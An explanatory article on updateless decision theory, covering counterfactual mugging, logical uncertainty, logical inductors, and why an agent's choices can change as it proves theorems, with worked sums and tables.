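# Updateless decision theory and the temporal inconsistency of agents that prove more theorems over time

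## What is an updateless agent, and how can it be unsure about mathematics?

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice in which an agent acts on the plan it would have chosen before it saw any evidence. In most theories of choice, an agent observes something, revises its probabilities, and takes the action that now looks best. An updateless agent instead ranks complete plans, called policies, by the probabilities it started with (its prior), and then does whatever the best policy prescribes for what it has observed. Wei Dai proposed the theory in 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, and revised it in 2010. Its main attraction is that the agent's earlier and later selves should not disagree about what to do, since both use the same prior.

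In 2016 Abram Demski, building on work by Dai, Vladimir Nesov and Vladimir Slepnev, pointed out a way for the disagreement between an agent's earlier and later selves to return. An agent can learn without observing the world, by proving theorems. If its choices follow its latest mathematical beliefs, the two selves can disagree over a piece of arithmetic. We start with the ordinary version of the disagreement, which involves a coin and no arithmetic.

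### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, the traditional name for a perfectly honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The agent first hears about this arrangement after the coin has landed tails, when Omega asks for the money.

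Nesov ruled out two easy reasons to pay. The deal is offered only once, so the agent cannot pay now in the hope of better luck next time. Nor can it suppose that a copy of itself in another branch of a quantum universe is collecting the prize. Paying therefore costs the agent $100 and brings in nothing.

Before the toss the sums looked different:

Policy of paying: ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950

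Policy of refusing: ½ × $0 + ½ × $0 = $0

After the toss, an agent that updates gives tails a probability of 1, and the comparison is between −$100 and $0. So it refuses. Had it known about the game in advance, it would have paid good money to prevent itself from refusing. Nesov's suggestion is a contract with a third party under which the agent forfeits $1,000 if it turns Omega down. Once the agent has signed, refusal on tails costs $1,000 and payment costs $100, so it pays, and the expected value of the game at the moment of signing is the full $4,950. With the contract it pays and without it it refuses, although its tastes and its understanding of the rules are the same in both cases. (Dai and Demski have Omega ask on heads instead of tails, and the sums vary from author to author. Nothing hangs on either.)

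The two best-known decision theories both behave this way, but they switch from committing to refusing at different times. Evidential decision theory (EDT) rates an action by how well things go given that the agent takes it, while causal decision theory (CDT) rates it by what it causes. According to LessWrong's reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* (2025), an EDT agent will commit to paying at any time until it sees the coin. A CDT agent switches earlier if Omega predicts its choice by scanning it and running a simulation. Before the scan, the agent will commit, because its commitment will cause the simulation to pay. After the scan, it refuses, even though nobody has seen the coin yet, because it can no longer affect the simulation.

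Both verdicts rest on assumptions that a reader might contest. The EDT agent has to regard its choice as correlated with Omega's simulation, which is usual in the set-up but does not follow from EDT. Both agents also have to ignore the possibility that they are the simulation. An agent that takes this possibility seriously can pay for ordinary reasons, because it may be the copy whose answer decides whether the real agent gets $10,000.

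The conflict can also arise without a supernatural predictor. In the LessWrong entry, Alice threatens to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. Bob steals something small. Carrying out the threat would now take time and trouble and gain Alice nothing, so under CDT and standard game theory she lets the matter go. But Bob would not have stolen from her if she had been sure to follow through. Under UDT, Alice follows through if thefts from people like her are rare enough, because she then seldom has to retaliate and always benefits from the deterrence.

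### Temporal and reflective consistency

An agent is *temporally inconsistent* if its earlier self would bind its later self to an action that the later self would not choose. Many authors call this dynamic inconsistency. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a blog post, states the opposite property as the condition that a plan is rationally choosable if and only if it is rationally implementable. A plan is choosable if the agent could rationally settle on it in advance, certain of sticking to it, and implementable if the agent could rationally take each step when its time comes. In Nesov's problem, the only plan an updateful agent could rationally choose in advance is "pay on tails", but the only one it could rationally implement is "refuse on tails".

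Agents can also be temporally inconsistent because of how they discount future rewards. Economists often model people as hyperbolic discounters, for whom $100 in one week is worth the same as $200 in two weeks. If both dates are a year later, the same person clearly prefers the $200. This person's preferences change as the rewards draw nearer, a problem that exponential discounting removes. In counterfactual mugging, the agent's values stay the same, but it becomes inconsistent by revising its probabilities on new information, as textbooks recommend.

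An agent is *reflectively consistent* if, given the chance to rewrite its own decision procedure, it would leave the procedure unchanged. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) treat a test of this kind as a condition on rationality in general, arguing that a decision theory that recommends switching to a different one is in some sense inconsistent.

The two properties are easy to confuse because an updateful agent that foresees a counterfactual mugging lacks both. It wants to bind its later self, and it can do so by rewriting its own code. But an agent can have one property without the other. If an environment rewards programs for being written in Python rather than C++, an agent written in C++ would gladly rewrite itself, even though its earlier and later selves agree about what to do. Demski and colleagues set such environments aside as unfair, because success in them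 depends on something other than how well the agent chooses. The timing of the agent's chance to rewrite itself also matters. An updateful agent that inspects its decision procedure only after the coin has landed tails will find nothing to change, because by then it doesn't want to become the sort of agent that pays.

### The two versions of UDT

Let π be the agent's policy, so that π(o) is its response to observation o. Let u be utility, and let E be an expectation taken under the agent's prior. An EDT agent that has seen o picks the action a with the highest value of

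E[ u | o and π(o) = a ].

Dai's first theory, UDT 1.0, drops the observation from the evidence:

**UDT 1.0:** on seeing o, choose the action a that maximises E[ u | π(o) = a ].

The observation still appears in the formula to label the response under consideration, but it no longer rules out any possibilities. In Nesov's problem, where "asked" is the observation that Omega is asking for money, E[ u | asked and π(asked) = pay ] is −$100, while E[ u | π(asked) = pay ] is $4,950. The EDT agent refuses because the first figure is below zero, and the UDT agent pays because the second is above zero. The UDT agent's policy appears on both sides of the definition, but Demski and colleagues note that this apparent circularity is not a problem because a program can contain a description of itself.

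Dai first put the idea in terms of programs in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which treats the world as a program that calls the agent's decision algorithm as a subroutine. By choosing an output, the agent determines how the rest of the program will run. Dai's version of the mugging is a few lines of code in which the agent starts with $100. In the branch where Omega asks, the agent ends with nothing if it pays and with $100 if it refuses. In the other branch, a second subroutine predicts what the agent would have done if asked, and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "pay". Averaged over the two branches, paying leaves the agent with $5,050 and refusing with $100, again a difference of $4,950. The agent's answer and the prediction are linked logically, not causally, because both depend on what the same algorithm returns for the same input. Even if the prediction is imperfect, the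 agent should pay at these stakes as long as its paying makes a prediction of "pay" more likely by more than one percentage point.

An updateless agent can still respond to what it sees, as Dai showed with an example. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws them out one by one, and before each draw the agent must state the probability that the ball will be red. A logarithmic rule scores its forecasts. The policy with the best average score over all possible orders of drawing is to state the fraction of red among the remaining balls, which is 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball, and 3/8 after two. An updateless agent that adopts this policy behaves just as if it were updating. Its behavior differs from that of an updating agent only where an action in one branch affects the payoff in another.

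When updatelessness does affect an agent's choice, the choice depends heavily on the prior. One reader of Nesov's post imagined a rival being, No-mega, that pays $10,000 to anyone who *would have refused* Omega. Suppose the agent's prior gives probability p to meeting No-mega and 1 − p to playing Nesov's game with Omega. The policy of paying is then worth (1 − p) × $4,950, and the policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. Even when an updateless agent is certain it has met Omega, it must still use its original value of p in this calculation. Other readers replied that beings that reward willingness to pay Omega are about as likely as No-mega and cancel it out. They may well be right, but this is a claim about which prior is reasonable, and UDT does not supply one.

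UDT 1.0 had a defect, which Dai corrected in 2010. Demski and colleagues illustrate it with an experimenter who asks the agent to press a red or green button, erases its memory of the press, tells it that this is the second round, and has it press again. Two greens earn $10, two reds earn $5, and a mixed pair earns nothing. The agent knows these terms throughout. UDT 1.0 evaluates one response at a time and relies on its prior to predict the other. If it gives probability r to the other press being red, whatever it does now, then red has an expected value of $5 × r and green $10 × (1 − r), so it presses red whenever r exceeds 2/3. If it reasons the same way both times, it earns $5 instead of $10.

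The problem arises because the two occasions look different to the agent. If the experimenter didn't tell the agent which press was which, a single response would cover both, and UDT 1.0 would choose green. The LessWrong entry has a variant in which the other press never happens. The agent sees a coin land and chooses between $10 and $20, but gets nothing if a simulation of it that saw the other face would have chosen differently. UDT 1.0 may choose $10 here, again because it expects the simulation to do the same.

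Dai's remedy was to choose all the responses together:

**UDT 1.1:** choose the policy q that maximises E[ u | π = q ], and on seeing o do q(o).

In the button example, the four policies are worth $10, $5, $0 and $0, and UDT 1.1 chooses the first. Choosing a policy can take a great deal of computation, because a policy covers every observation the agent might ever make. Demski and colleagues think it infeasible to build a powerful agent that settles all its responses in one enormous calculation. A realistic agent has to do some new thinking when it finds itself in a situation, which involves the kind of learning that the formulas leave out.

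### Probabilities for mathematical statements

The gap is easiest to see in Dai's original notation, which McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, set out with some care. Let X be the agent's input, Y a possible output, and H a complete record of how each of the world-programs might run. The agent computes, for every Y,

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, H) × U(H),

summing over all the records H, and returns the Y with the highest total. In UDT 1.1 a whole mapping from inputs to outputs takes the place of X and Y. The function U is utility. M is what Dai called the agent's "mathematical intuition", and it yields the probability that the programs would run as H describes if the agent returned Y. How M arrives at its numbers is not part of the formalism. What a given program does when one of its subroutines returns a given value is a question of mathematics, and Dai wrote that handling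 uncertainty about such questions was an open problem. M was a placeholder for the solution.

Ordinary probability theory cannot describe an agent that is unsure about mathematics, because it assumes *logical omniscience*: a reasoner who obeys its laws is already certain of everything that follows from what it knows. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) shows this with an example. Let φ be the statement that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, and suppose φ is true. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, since any statement implies a mathematical truth. By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. So a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of φ as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. The statistician I. J. Good recognized the problem in 1950.

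No actual reasoner is like this. Garrabrant and colleagues ask the reader to picture a computer with an input wire and an output wire, running a known program. Someone might be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss they did not see, which is empirical uncertainty. Or they might be unsure because the program computes the parity of that same digit of pi and they have not done the calculation. This is *logical uncertainty*, uncertainty about a statement settled by a proof or computation the reasoner has not yet carried out. Thinking longer, without any new observation, will remove logical uncertainty but not empirical uncertainty.

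In the meantime, the reasoner needs a probability. Garrabrant and colleagues hold that where nothing better is available, a reasoner should go by how often similar statements are true. Someone with no quick way to predict the far digits of pi should therefore assign a probability of about 10% to a given distant digit being a 7. Five of the ten digits are even, so the probability that the digit is even is about 1/2. These probabilities reflect the reasoner's uncertainty rather than any chance in pi, whose digits could not have been different. For the purposes of a bet, though, the reasoner is in much the same position as someone waiting for a fair coin to land, so a digit of pi can stand in for Omega's coin.

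Updateless agents need logical uncertainty even in problems that don't involve the digits of pi. An agent's action is a mathematical consequence of its source code and its input, so a logically omniscient agent that knew its own code would already know its action and would give every alternative a probability of zero. To evaluate E[ u | π(o) = a ] for one of those alternatives, it would have to suppose something it knew to be contradictory. Demski and colleagues note that their own formulas avoid this problem if the agent does not already know the details of its policy.

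It is less clear what would make one set of mathematical probabilities better than another. The classic defence of the laws of probability is the Dutch book argument, which says that a reasoner who breaks them will accept a set of bets on which it is sure to lose. That standard is too harsh for mathematical uncertainty. The philosopher Ellery Eells observed in 1990 that a bookmaker can guarantee a win by knowing just one logical fact that the reasoner does not. For example, anyone who has computed the digit can take money from a reasoner who gives it a 1/2 chance of being even.

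Garrabrant and colleagues keep the idea but limit the bookmaker's computing power. A *logical inductor* is an algorithm that treats mathematical sentences as shares in a market. A share is worth $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents amounts to a probability of 1/2. Each day, a slow deductive process adds to a list of proved theorems, and the algorithm publishes new prices. Traders buy and sell at those prices, using strategies that a computer can generate in polynomial time (roughly, with a feasible amount of work). The algorithm counts as a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a finite sum. If the market kept pricing "the nth digit of pi is a 7" at 30 cents for digit after digit, a trader could sell every share and pay out on about one in ten, gaining an average of 20 cents per share. The prices must therefore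 settle near 10 cents, long before anyone computes the digits. To find its prices, the algorithm merges more and more traders into one large trader and looks for prices at which this large trader would not trade.

A *universal inductor* is a sequence predictor that, given enough time, does as well as any computable predictor, up to a constant amount of error. It is modelled on Ray Solomonoff's 1964 work, which led to an ideal but uncomputable predictor that gives every computable sequence some prior probability and favours simple hypotheses.

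The guarantees for logical inductors mostly concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as impractical because it wastes resources, may take extremely long to reach good probabilities, and does not choose which questions are worth thinking about. A logical inductor does supply a definite value for the probability p in the UDT formulas when the uncertain statements are mathematical, but its probabilities change from day to day. It may assign 1/2 to a distant digit being even for a long time, then move to nearly 0 or nearly 1 once a proof is found. It also learns to predict that its later probabilities will be more accurate than its present ones. Dai's formulas use a single prior, so an agent that takes its prior from a logical inductor must take it from a particular day.

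## How does proving a theorem set an agent against its earlier self?

Later in 2009, Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* replaced Omega's coin with a digit of pi. In this version, called *logical counterfactual mugging*, Omega announces that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8 and asks the agent for $100 because 8 is even. Had the digit been odd, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, provided that the agent would have handed over the $100 for an even digit. Nesov meant the problem to break the intuition that a coin could have landed differently but a mathematical truth could not have been different. He thought the coin and the digit were essentially the same for an agent that has yet to work out the digit.

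Demski's version, in *Naturalistic Logical Updates* (2016), uses the millionth binary digit of pi. If the digit is zero, Omega, a predictor, asks the agent for $100. If it is one, Omega pays the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have paid on a zero. Omega commits to these rules before it computes the digit, so it cannot offer the game only when it would collect the $100.

When the digit is one, Omega has to work out what the agent would have done if a mathematical truth had been different. Nesov imagined Omega editing a copy of the agent's program to replace the result of the calculation with the opposite answer. Wei Dai doubted that the question has an objective answer, but we will assume for now that it does.

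In Vladimir Slepnev's *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), the agent must choose its decision rule while it is still too weak to calculate the digit, knowing that it will be strong enough by the time Omega asks.

### One agent before and after the proof

Take an agent that runs UDT and has not computed the digit. It gives zero and one a probability of 1/2 each. Write E₀ for its expectations at this stage, and "asked" for the observation that Omega is asking for money:

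E₀[ u | π(asked) = pay ] = $4,950

E₀[ u | π(asked) = refuse ] = $0

The sums are the same as for the coin, and the agent plans to pay.

It then runs a program that computes binary digits of pi, and the millionth comes out as zero. In doing so it has proved a theorem. As Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Uniform Coherence*, point out, a record of the steps a program went through is a proof of what the program outputs. Write E₁ for the agent's expectations now that it has the proof. The probability of a one has fallen to nothing, and the $10,000 has gone with it:

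E₁[ u | π(asked) = pay ] = −$100

E₁[ u | π(asked) = refuse ] = $0

So the agent refuses when Omega asks it to pay. Its values, its understanding of the rules and its decision theory are the same as before. But its earlier self would have bound it to pay if that self had foreseen the calculation, so the agent is temporally inconsistent in the sense defined for the coin.

The early self has good reason to worry, because refusing on a zero costs it money if the digit is one. In that case, Omega asks what the agent would have done on a zero. The agent would have proved that the digit was zero and refused, so Omega keeps the $10,000. An agent that will do the calculation can therefore expect $0 whether the digit is zero or one.

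The early plan looks bizarre to the later self. Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018) observes that paying benefits other versions of the agent, which the one making the decision no longer thinks exist. With a coin, the agent can at least picture the toss going the other way, but here it has proved that the world where it would collect the $10,000 is contradictory. Slepnev compared Omega's request, as the later self sees it, to being asked to pay because 2 + 2 = 4.

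### Why UDT's formula does not prevent the change

UDT's formula never conditions on observations, but it contains an expectation that the agent has to calculate with whatever mathematics it knows. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the agent receives an input and then consults its "mathematical intuition" to work out how the world-programs would run for each possible output. Dai was right that this involves no explicit updating on the input. However, the agent consults its current intuition, which includes every theorem it has proved so far, so proving a theorem changes the prior itself.

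This gives the agent an odd double standard. Suppose it has not calculated the digit, and Omega, which never lies, tells it that the digit is zero. The agent treats this as an observation, so it leaves it out when comparing policies, keeps its probability of 1/2, and pays. If the agent instead calculates that the digit is zero, it refuses to pay, even though it has learned the same fact from an equally reliable source.

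A reader of Slepnev's post traced the gap to UDT's assumption that the agent has more than enough computing power. Such an agent starts with a fixed collection of possible worlds and already understands everything about them, so it can only learn from an observation where in the collection it is. An agent that learns from a proof finds out how some of the worlds turn out, or whether they belong in the collection. The policy that was best over the old collection may not be best over the new one. The reader thought this broke UDT's assumptions, and was inclined to say that the agent should not pay.

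A UDT agent already supposes something mathematically false whenever it considers an action that it will not take. Demski anticipated the reply that this might let UDT cope with the problem. But the agent makes such suppositions only about its own actions, so it keeps the digits of pi as it knows them and never considers a world in which they differ.

UDT 1.1 has the same problem. It compares whole policies, but it evaluates them under E₁, where any policy that includes paying when asked is worth $100 less than an otherwise identical policy that refuses.

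### How sure must the agent be before it refuses?

A proof takes the agent all the way to certainty, but its choice changes before that. Let p be its credence that the digit is zero, the case in which it must pay. The policy of paying is worth

(1 − p) × $10,000 − p × $100 = $10,000 − $10,100 × p,

and refusing is worth nothing. The agent pays while 10,000(1 − p) exceeds 100p, which means while p is below 10,000/10,100, or about 0.990. Put as odds, it pays until it thinks a zero 100 times as likely as a one, because the prize is 100 times the payment.

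An agent could approach this point gradually. Suppose it has several quick programs that each get a binary digit of pi right nine times in ten, with independent errors, and one after another they report a zero.

| What the agent has done | Credence in zero | Value of the policy of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.5 | $4,950 |
| Run one quick program | 0.9 | $910 |
| Run two | 0.988 | $23 |
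| Run three | 0.9986 | −$86 |
| Proved the digit | 1 | −$100 |

The third program makes the agent switch from paying to refusing, well before there is any proof. A bigger prize would delay the switch. With a prize of $1,000,000, the agent would keep paying until its credence reached about 0.9999. No finite prize raises the threshold to 1, so an agent that is certain of what it has proved will always refuse after the proof. An agent that allowed a one-in-a-million chance of an error in its own calculation would still pay if the prize were above roughly $100 million.

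The last column also gives the most the agent would spend on a binding commitment, assuming that it would otherwise complete the proof and that it owes the fee whatever the digit is. At the outset, being bound is worth $4,950 and being free is worth $0, so it would spend up to $4,950. If it thought it had only a one-in-three chance of doing the calculation, it would spend up to $1,650. After one quick program has returned a zero, its limit is $910, and after three have done so, it would refuse the commitment even if it were free. The agent therefore has to bind itself while it still knows fairly little about the digit. Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) makes the related point that an agent settling its policy at an early stage will choose to pay only if the digit is too hard to compute at that stage.

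Instead of buying a contract, the early agent would be willing to pay the same $4,950 to have someone take the pi program away.

### When do the two selves agree?

Most theorems cause no such trouble. To see which ones do, let φ be the statement that the agent will prove, let p be its early credence in φ, and let a be what it does once it has the proof. The payoff is U(a) if φ is true and V(a) if φ is false. The early self ranks actions by

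p × U(a) + (1 − p) × V(a),

while the later self, for whom φ is certain, ranks them by U(a) alone. If V(a) is the same for every action, the second term is a constant and the two rankings coincide. For a conflict, then, payoffs in the world that the proof rules out must depend on what the agent does in the world that remains.

Such a dependence makes conflict possible but does not guarantee it. If the later self's favourite action is a, the early self will prefer some other action b only when

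(1 − p) × [ V(b) − V(a) ] > p × [ U(a) − U(b) ].

In Demski's problem, the earlier self gives each outcome a probability of 1/2, so a policy of paying has an expected gain of $5,000 and an expected loss of $50. The earlier self therefore prefers to pay, while the later self, having proved the theorem, prefers to refuse. If Omega offered a prize of only $80, the expected gain would be $40, and both selves would refuse.

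According to Demski, proving a theorem is harmless when nobody in the other worlds is at all likely to be simulating the agent as it is in this one. An updateless agent should then choose almost exactly as an agent that updates on its theorems would. This covers most of the mathematics anyone does. When an engineer calculates the load on a bridge, what she builds doesn't affect anything in the impossible world where the sum comes out differently.

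A straight bet on the same digit shows how much the dependence matters. Someone offers the agent $10,000 if the millionth digit is one, against a loss of $100 if it is zero. Taking the bet blind is worth $4,950, exactly as much as the policy of paying Omega. If the agent can compute the digit first, it will take the bet on a one and decline on a zero, which is worth ½ × $10,000 + ½ × $0 = $5,000. The early self wants its later self to do the calculation and use the answer, and would pay up to $50 for the chance. In the mugging, the same calculation destroys $4,950 of value. Declining the bet on a zero leaves the winnings on a one untouched, whereas refusing Omega on a zero forfeits them. (For an agent that must fix a single answer in advance the two gambles are equivalent, and Slepnev built an argument for paying on that equivalence.)

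The dependence can arise without a near-omniscient predictor. Scott Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) gives keeping secrets and playing poker as examples. People who want to be able to keep secrets do well to be evasive even when they have nothing to hide, so that their evasiveness reveals nothing when they do. They accept a small social disadvantage in one situation to do better in another that they know they are not in. Similarly, how a poker player bets on a weak hand affects how the other players interpret her bets on a strong one. These cases involve ordinary facts rather than theorems, but the payoffs have the same structure.

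Trade can also set an agent against its earlier self. Slepnev took his problem from Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012), which concerns two agents, one that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staples. Omega computes the millionth decimal digit of pi. If it is odd, the paperclip agent gets control of a universe that can yield either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If it is even, the staple agent gets control of a universe that can yield either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. Before either agent knows the digit, both would agree that the winner will hand control to the loser, since each would exchange a half chance of 10¹⁰ for a half chance of 10²⁰. But once the paperclip agent learns that the digit is odd, honouring the bargain would mean giving up 10¹⁰ paperclips and getting none in return.

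In the discussion below Dai's post, one participant pointed out that an agent running Dai's original UDT would, if given the chance before it knew the digit, rewrite itself into an agent that hands over control. Another answered that an informed winner should keep everything, arguing that an agent learns from a coin toss which of two equally real possibilities it is in, but learns from a calculation that one of them does not exist, and has no reason to make sacrifices for a world that does not exist. The second participant changed sides more than once during the exchange. The inconsistency remains under either position, since the ignorant agent and the informed one still want different things, and the disagreement is about which of them to side with.

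### Trouble for mathematical estimates that improve with time

Demski called an agent that knows the digit "smart" and one that does not "dumb", and concluded that dumb agents do not want to become smart. More generally, he said that a UDT-like agent that improves its beliefs by proving more theorems will be temporally inconsistent. This holds only for problems in which the ruled-out world depends on the agent's choice. In a straight bet, dumb agents do want to become smart. But an agent that might face a problem with that dependence has some reason to be wary of proving more theorems.

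Demski thought that this called into question a whole family of approaches to logical uncertainty, those that rely on estimates that get better with more time. His example was *uniform coherence*. An assignment of probabilities is coherent if it gives every theorem a probability of 1 and every contradiction 0, and if the probability of φ always equals that of "φ and ψ" plus that of "φ and not ψ". No program can compute a coherent assignment, because it would have to be certain of the result of every computation that ever finishes. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore consider programs that give each sentence φ an estimate Mₙ(φ) at stage n and revise it as n grows. Asking only that the estimates become coherent in the limit is too weak, since a program could then give φ any number it liked until it found a proof. A program is uniformly coherent if it meets three further conditions:

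- Its estimate for a contradiction tends to 0.
- If a fast (polynomial-time) procedure lists sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, each of which provably implies the next, then Mₙ(φₙ) settles down to a limit.
- If fast procedures list three series of sentences such that, for every n, exactly one of the three nth sentences is provably true, then the estimates for those three at stage n tend to a sum of 1.

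Together these conditions force the program to pick up patterns before it can prove them. For example, if a fast procedure lists only theorems φ₁, φ₂, …, then Mₙ(φₙ) must approach 1, even if the proofs are far too long to find by stage n.

They also imply that the estimate for each theorem tends to 1. If the millionth binary digit of pi is zero, the statement that it is zero is a theorem, so the estimate for it must eventually pass 0.990 and stay above it. This convergence makes the estimates useful, but it also guarantees that a UDT agent that started with an estimate near 1/2 and always used the latest one would begin by planning to pay Omega and end by refusing.

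The doubt applied to Demski's own work. Garrabrant's *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* (2015) defined uniform coherence but left open whether any program could achieve it. Garrabrant, Demski and colleagues later showed that a modified version of one of Demski's algorithms could. Demski's *Is logic epistemically appropriate?* (May 2016) still calls sequences of improving estimates "the most promising overall approach".

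That post adds a complaint that does not depend on Omega. The argument for agreement in isolated problems assumes that when the agent proves φ, its other probabilities become what they previously were conditional on φ. Estimates that improve over time need not change this way. An agent might first think ψ 70% likely if φ is true, then prove φ and estimate ψ at 40%. Its earlier self would want it to accept an even-money bet on ψ if φ is true, but its later self would decline. Demski argued that an agent that foresees such departures will want to rewrite itself to remove them, because they lower its expected utility by its current estimates. This complaint seems less general than the one from counterfactual mugging, since it applies only when the agent can predict the departures. An agent that expects its later estimates to be more accurate, as a logical inductor learns to do, may have little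 reason to object.

A logical inductor is still vulnerable to the mugging, even with better estimates. In his 2017 post, Garrabrant has an agent choose between 5 and 10 units of utility after learning a bit, 0 or 1, that a powerful predictor does not yet know. If the bit is 1, the agent also receives a large reward, provided the predictor expects that it would have taken the 5 on a 0. The best plan is to take the 5 on a 0 and the 10 on a 1. But an agent guided by a logical inductor's current prices learns to take the 10 almost every time and misses the reward, because the predictor's expectation does not affect its payoff on a 0, and on a 1 it has no control over what it would have done on a 0. Before learning the bit, the same agent might want to commit to taking the 5, which Garrabrant called "a failure of reflective stability". A Bayesian agent could avoid the failure by returning to its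 prior and choosing a policy from there. Garrabrant did not know how to do the same with a logical inductor, whose beliefs do not take the form of a prior plus evidence.

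## Why should an agent mind disagreeing with its earlier self?

Changing one's mind after learning something is usually good sense. The agent that planned to pay Omega and then refused had learned a true fact by a sound method, and nobody expects an engineer to stand by the guess she made before she did the sum. To call the agent's change of mind a defect, then, takes an argument. Vladimir Slepnev gave one in 2012, in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*

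### Writing a successor

Slepnev treated a commitment as a piece of programming. An agent that wants to bind its later self is in much the same position as an AI that has to write the program that will replace it.

1. An AI must write a program P, which will face counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi. Whatever P wins or loses goes to the AI.
2. The AI cannot compute the digit, but P will have all the computing power it needs.
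3. Only one bit of P matters, namely whether it pays when Omega asks.
4. If P pays, the AI wins $10,000 on one value of the digit and loses $100 on the other. If P refuses, the AI gets nothing on either. Setting the bit is therefore the same choice as accepting or declining a bet on the digit at those stakes.
5. An AI that bets on digits of pi at all will accept this bet. So it writes a P that pays, knowing that P will hold a proof that the bet has lost.

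The AI can also be its own successor. If it would refuse after computing the digit, it is not the program it would have written, and it would rewrite itself given the chance. Slepnev concluded that reflective consistency seems to force the agent to adopt a *logical prior*, a fixed assignment of probabilities to mathematical statements, and to follow it permanently, even after refuting some of those statements. He found this startling and asked whether the agent could avoid it.

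The fifth step requires only that the agent assign odds to digits of pi it has not computed. People do this too, as Yuan (2016) points out in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, although nobody has proved that the ten digits occur equally often in pi.

When Slepnev first put the argument forward, in the discussion below Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, the third step drew the objection that P need not be limited to one bit, since it could compute the digit and act on the result. But computing the digit gives P no further options. Omega asks for money only when the digit has the losing value, so "pay if asked and the digit is the losing one" amounts to "pay if asked". The objection would work for a straight bet on the digit. Slepnev briefly thought it defeated his argument, then decided that it did not, and he seems to have been right.

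The argument shows that the early AI would write a program that pays, but it doesn't show that P itself has a reason to pay. One participant in the later discussion thought logical priors were very likely the right answer to "what kind of AI should I write?", but "what decision theory should I be following?" seemed much harder. To get from the first question to the second, Slepnev needs the principle that a good decision theory always does what it would have committed to in advance. He listed this principle as a premise in his first version, and readers asked how anyone could be so sure of it. No theorem could show that agents who follow it do best in every environment, since an environment might penalize agents for following it.

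The argument also leaves open which day's ignorance the agent should preserve. An AI that already knew the digit when it wrote P would write a P that refuses. One suggestion in the discussion was to go by what the AI's programmers know. The AI may then stay unsure of the millionth digit of pi if they are unsure of it, but not of the first digit, which they know.

### A bargain in place of a prediction

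In logical counterfactual mugging, Omega has to work out what the agent would have done if a theorem had been false. Anyone who doubts that this question has an answer can reject the problem. Dai's bargaining problem is harder to reject because Omega makes no prediction about either agent. It only uses the digit to decide whether the paperclip agent or the staple agent gets the universe. The loser then asks the winner to honour the deal that both would have made before they knew the digit.

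Dai thought this problem had an advantage over the mugging because it can be stated without settling what the staple agent would have done if it had won, although the paperclip agent may have to think about that. Another participant replied that the paperclip agent cannot tell whether the deal is fair without knowing this. That is surely correct, because a staple agent that would have kept everything has nothing to trade. The problem therefore still involves a *counterlogical*, a claim about what would be true if a mathematical truth were false, but the counterlogical is now part of the players' reasoning instead of the rules of the game.

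The payoffs resemble a prisoner's dilemma in which the two agents gain from cooperating only while neither knows which has won. If both foresee that the winner will keep control once it knows, each expects a much lower payoff than before. One participant, who had been arguing that the winner should keep everything, was troubled to find that learning a fact could lower an agent's prospects *whatever the fact was*.

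Dai left open whether the staple agent was right. If it was, agents should honour deals they would have made before they learned facts they now know, and he asked whether this extends even to deals an agent would have made before it knew that 1 + 1 = 2. If the staple agent was wrong, it may follow that the paperclip agent should have turned down the exchange even before it knew the digit, but that seems wrong too, given the odds at the time.

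One participant defended giving up control without appealing to impossible worlds. About half of all logical coins fall each way, so an agent that always pays will do better over many such problems than one that never does. The other side replied that an agent that keeps everything gets the whole of each particular prize, and that sharing out all the possible prizes is a different problem. Both sides then agreed that if one cannot isolate a thought experiment from others like it, one should restate it to include them. Doing better over many problems may be a good reason to pay in practice, but it does not explain why an agent should pay when it knows there is only one game.

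Dai's more practical example has two people negotiating over the goals of an AI they are building together. They could fix the weight of each person's goals now, knowing that the weights will probably look wrong once they learn how powerful and efficient the AI is. Or they could give the AI both sets of goals and let it work out a bargain when it knows more. Waiting uses better information, but by then the facts may favour one side so heavily that it has no reason to compromise.

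### Reasons for the self that knows the digit

Demski accepted Slepnev's conclusion. In *Naturalistic Logical Updates*, he proposed that an agent should keep using its early probabilities for mathematical statements, as it does for coins, because this has the highest expected value for an agent that is still unsure of the mathematics. That calculation is correct, but an agent that has since learned the mathematics calculates that refusing is better. Expected value cannot be used to choose between the ignorant agent and the informed one, because each calculates it from its own probabilities.

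One argument for siding with the ignorant agent is that people work out a decision theory before they face the choices it will guide. At that stage the digit is unknown and the policy of paying is better. The informed agent could accept this as advice to its earlier self and still see no reason to hand over $100.

Demski also reported an argument by Scott Garrabrant that the informed agent might accept from its current point of view. Suppose Omega learns what the agent would do if the digit were zero by simulating the agent and deceiving the simulation into thinking that the digit is zero. The simulated agent has what looks like a proof, just as the real one would, so an agent with such a proof cannot be sure that it is the real one. If it is the simulation, the digit is actually one, and its answer decides whether the real agent gets $10,000.

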